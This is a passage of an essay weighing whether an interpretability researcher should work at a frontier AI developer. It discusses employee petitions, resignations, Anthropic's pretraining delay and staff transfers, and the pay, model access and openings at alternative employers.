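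Staff at frontier developers have publicly tried to influence decisions several times in 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that employees of the two companies urged their leaders to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The letter is good evidence that staff will oppose a deal their employer may want, but much weaker evidence that they can stop it.

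A larger effort followed on 28 July with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, more than 1,300 employees had signed, and Gottheimer became one of the members of Congress to back it (2026, *STATEMENT*).

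Senior executives also signed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement asked for government action, which is easier for an employer to support than a demand that the company itself slow down. The signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. Staff influenced the public debate, but we can't tell how far they pushed their employers and how far their employers were already willing to go.

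The resignations that followed were individual decisions. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. They feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. The worry about being replaced is the term *R* in the calculation. Remmelt's objection to reasoning about one person at a time applies to it, because if everyone on a team thinks this way, nobody leaves, however bad things get.

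Benton moved because people outside the companies can't see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and he doubts that governments will restrain AI while that remains true. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, which he thinks would change the companies' incentives.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 9 September had a more visible effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after his post, and says that calls for a slowdown from company chief executives added to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

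Coxon probably reached more people by leaving than he could have by staying, but his post attracted attention because he had worked at Anthropic. Joining a company therefore also gives a person the option of resigning publicly later. That option loses value as more people use it, because newspapers will give later resignations less coverage. Hubinger's reply is evidence that a senior employee can publicly criticise the company's preparations and keep his job, at least for now.

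The most significant decision came in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is about four times the size of the interpretability team in mid-2025, whereas critics worry about staff moving the other way.

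The delay came after the petition and the resignations, but a lot else had happened by then, so the timing doesn't show that pressure from staff caused it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, gives the drastic speed of progress since about the summer as the first reason for wanting to slow down. When Amodei announced the delay, he said that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He didn't credit the petition, the people who had left or any group of employees, so there is no basis for crediting the interpretability team.

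The transfer gives a rough idea of how much a decision can be worth. If 100 people spend a year on alignment and are as productive as the average safety researcher, that is 100 researcher-years, the value of *D* in the example. If all of Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees share the credit equally, each gets 0.02 researcher-years. If 20 people close to Amodei brought about the transfer, each gets 5, far more than most researchers could achieve in a year by any other means. The average employee's influence is therefore a poor guide to a particular candidate's. A candidate who expects to have much more than 0.02 should be able to explain why.

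In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the pause might be safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that someone would blow the whistle if the company was using the pause as cover. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a real sacrifice. If the second reader is right, safety-minded employees help just by being there, even if they persuade no one, because they make it riskier for a company to break a public promise.

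Candidates may also have some influence before their first day. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do. If this works, people who chose Anthropic for its interpretability research could get a rival to fund more of it by emailing the rival their reason.

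Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but sees a flaw. Anthropic hires people who fit its culture, so candidates have a reason to say they care about the practice even if they don't, and its rivals may then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. The method should also work in reverse, since a researcher who prefers a non-profit could tell Anthropic which of its practices put them off and have the same influence without taking the job.

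### Interpretability jobs elsewhere

The main alternatives for an interpretability researcher are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as Transluce, university groups such as David Bau's, and specialised companies such as Goodfire.

Barnes would like much more broadly useful safety research to happen outside frontier developers. She found it plausible that Redwood, with a tiny staff, had produced about as much useful alignment research as all the major companies together, though she admitted she knew its work better than theirs. She suspects companies' large systems slow researchers down, and that staff feel pressure to do whatever will get the next model released. They also tend to think about their own company's problems rather than the field's. An extra person adds less where many others already do similar work, which would make *S* − *R* smaller at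 Anthropic than at a non-profit.

But Barnes is most excited about getting the best-known safety methods into the models that companies release, and much of that work has to happen inside those companies. Her view therefore conflicts less with Nanda's than it seems. A researcher who wants to improve Gemini's safeguards should probably work at Google DeepMind, but this is less necessary for one studying how neural networks represent concepts.

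**Access to models.** Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters, and frontier developers keep those of their best models secret. Outsiders rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Barnes once thought publishing them was too dangerous, because nobody can undo it. She changed her mind partly because outside researchers have done so much good safety work with them, and she thinks governments need independent experts who can run their own experiments. Chinese developers have released many of these models, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A university researcher can therefore study models quite close to the frontier, but not what is unique to the newest version of Claude.

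Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who Amodei thinks should have access much like an employee's. Researchers at evaluation organisations, including the four that OpenAI has chosen, could eventually see more of a frontier model than Anthropic's own fellows, who mostly use public models.

Universities and government bodies generally can't match what frontier developers pay. Anthropic's fellowship offers a stipend about three times that of MATS, a non-profit, leaving housing aside, but its computing budget is only about 1.7 times as large. Many interpretability projects use models small enough that either budget covers a lot of work, but the difference matters to a researcher who wants to study the largest open-weight models.

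Start-ups can offer shares as well. Nolan describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company, so it would have to add another trillion dollars in value for its shares to double. Goodfire is far smaller, so it has more room to grow but is also much more likely to fail.

Barnes said barriers to publishing had made some company researchers unhappy and may have led some to leave. She described a communications team editing a blog post to make it sound more optimistic. University researchers have the most freedom to publish. Organisations that test unreleased models presumably have slightly less, since they would have to keep some findings confidential in return for access.

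Goodfire shows that working outside a frontier developer doesn't settle the employer worry. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire says it wants to help people audit and debug models and make precise changes to them. It also hopes to find better ways to train models and to make them more efficient, which are partly capabilities goals. If OpenAI had gone ahead with the purchase it explored, Goodfire's researchers would have become employees of a frontier developer without applying to one. For a candidate considering Goodfire, *C* is smaller than on a pretraining team but not zero.

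These employers couldn't hire everyone whom interpretability attracts. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people work full-time on interpretability worldwide. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 80 people work at interpretability organisations other than Anthropic. If those organisations grow by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gives for the whole field, and have to replace another 10% of their staff, they will have about 28 openings a year. MATS alone took on about 185 participants in the first eleven months of 2026. If a quarter of them worked on interpretability, about 46 people would be competing for those openings with graduates of other programmes and experienced researchers.

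More funding could create openings fairly quickly. Goodfire has its own fellowship and wants "radically more investment, energy, and talent" for the field. Senior researchers who can supervise newcomers are harder to add, and many work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a few left to start groups elsewhere, they might create more outside jobs than a large grant would.

Barnes might not want outside employers to hire everyone who wants to do interpretability. She thinks the field is promising but somewhat overrated given the investment it already gets, and she would like more people to work on helping humans judge the output of models with more knowledge than they have. A fellow who can't find an interpretability job outside the frontier developers could look for that kind of work instead.
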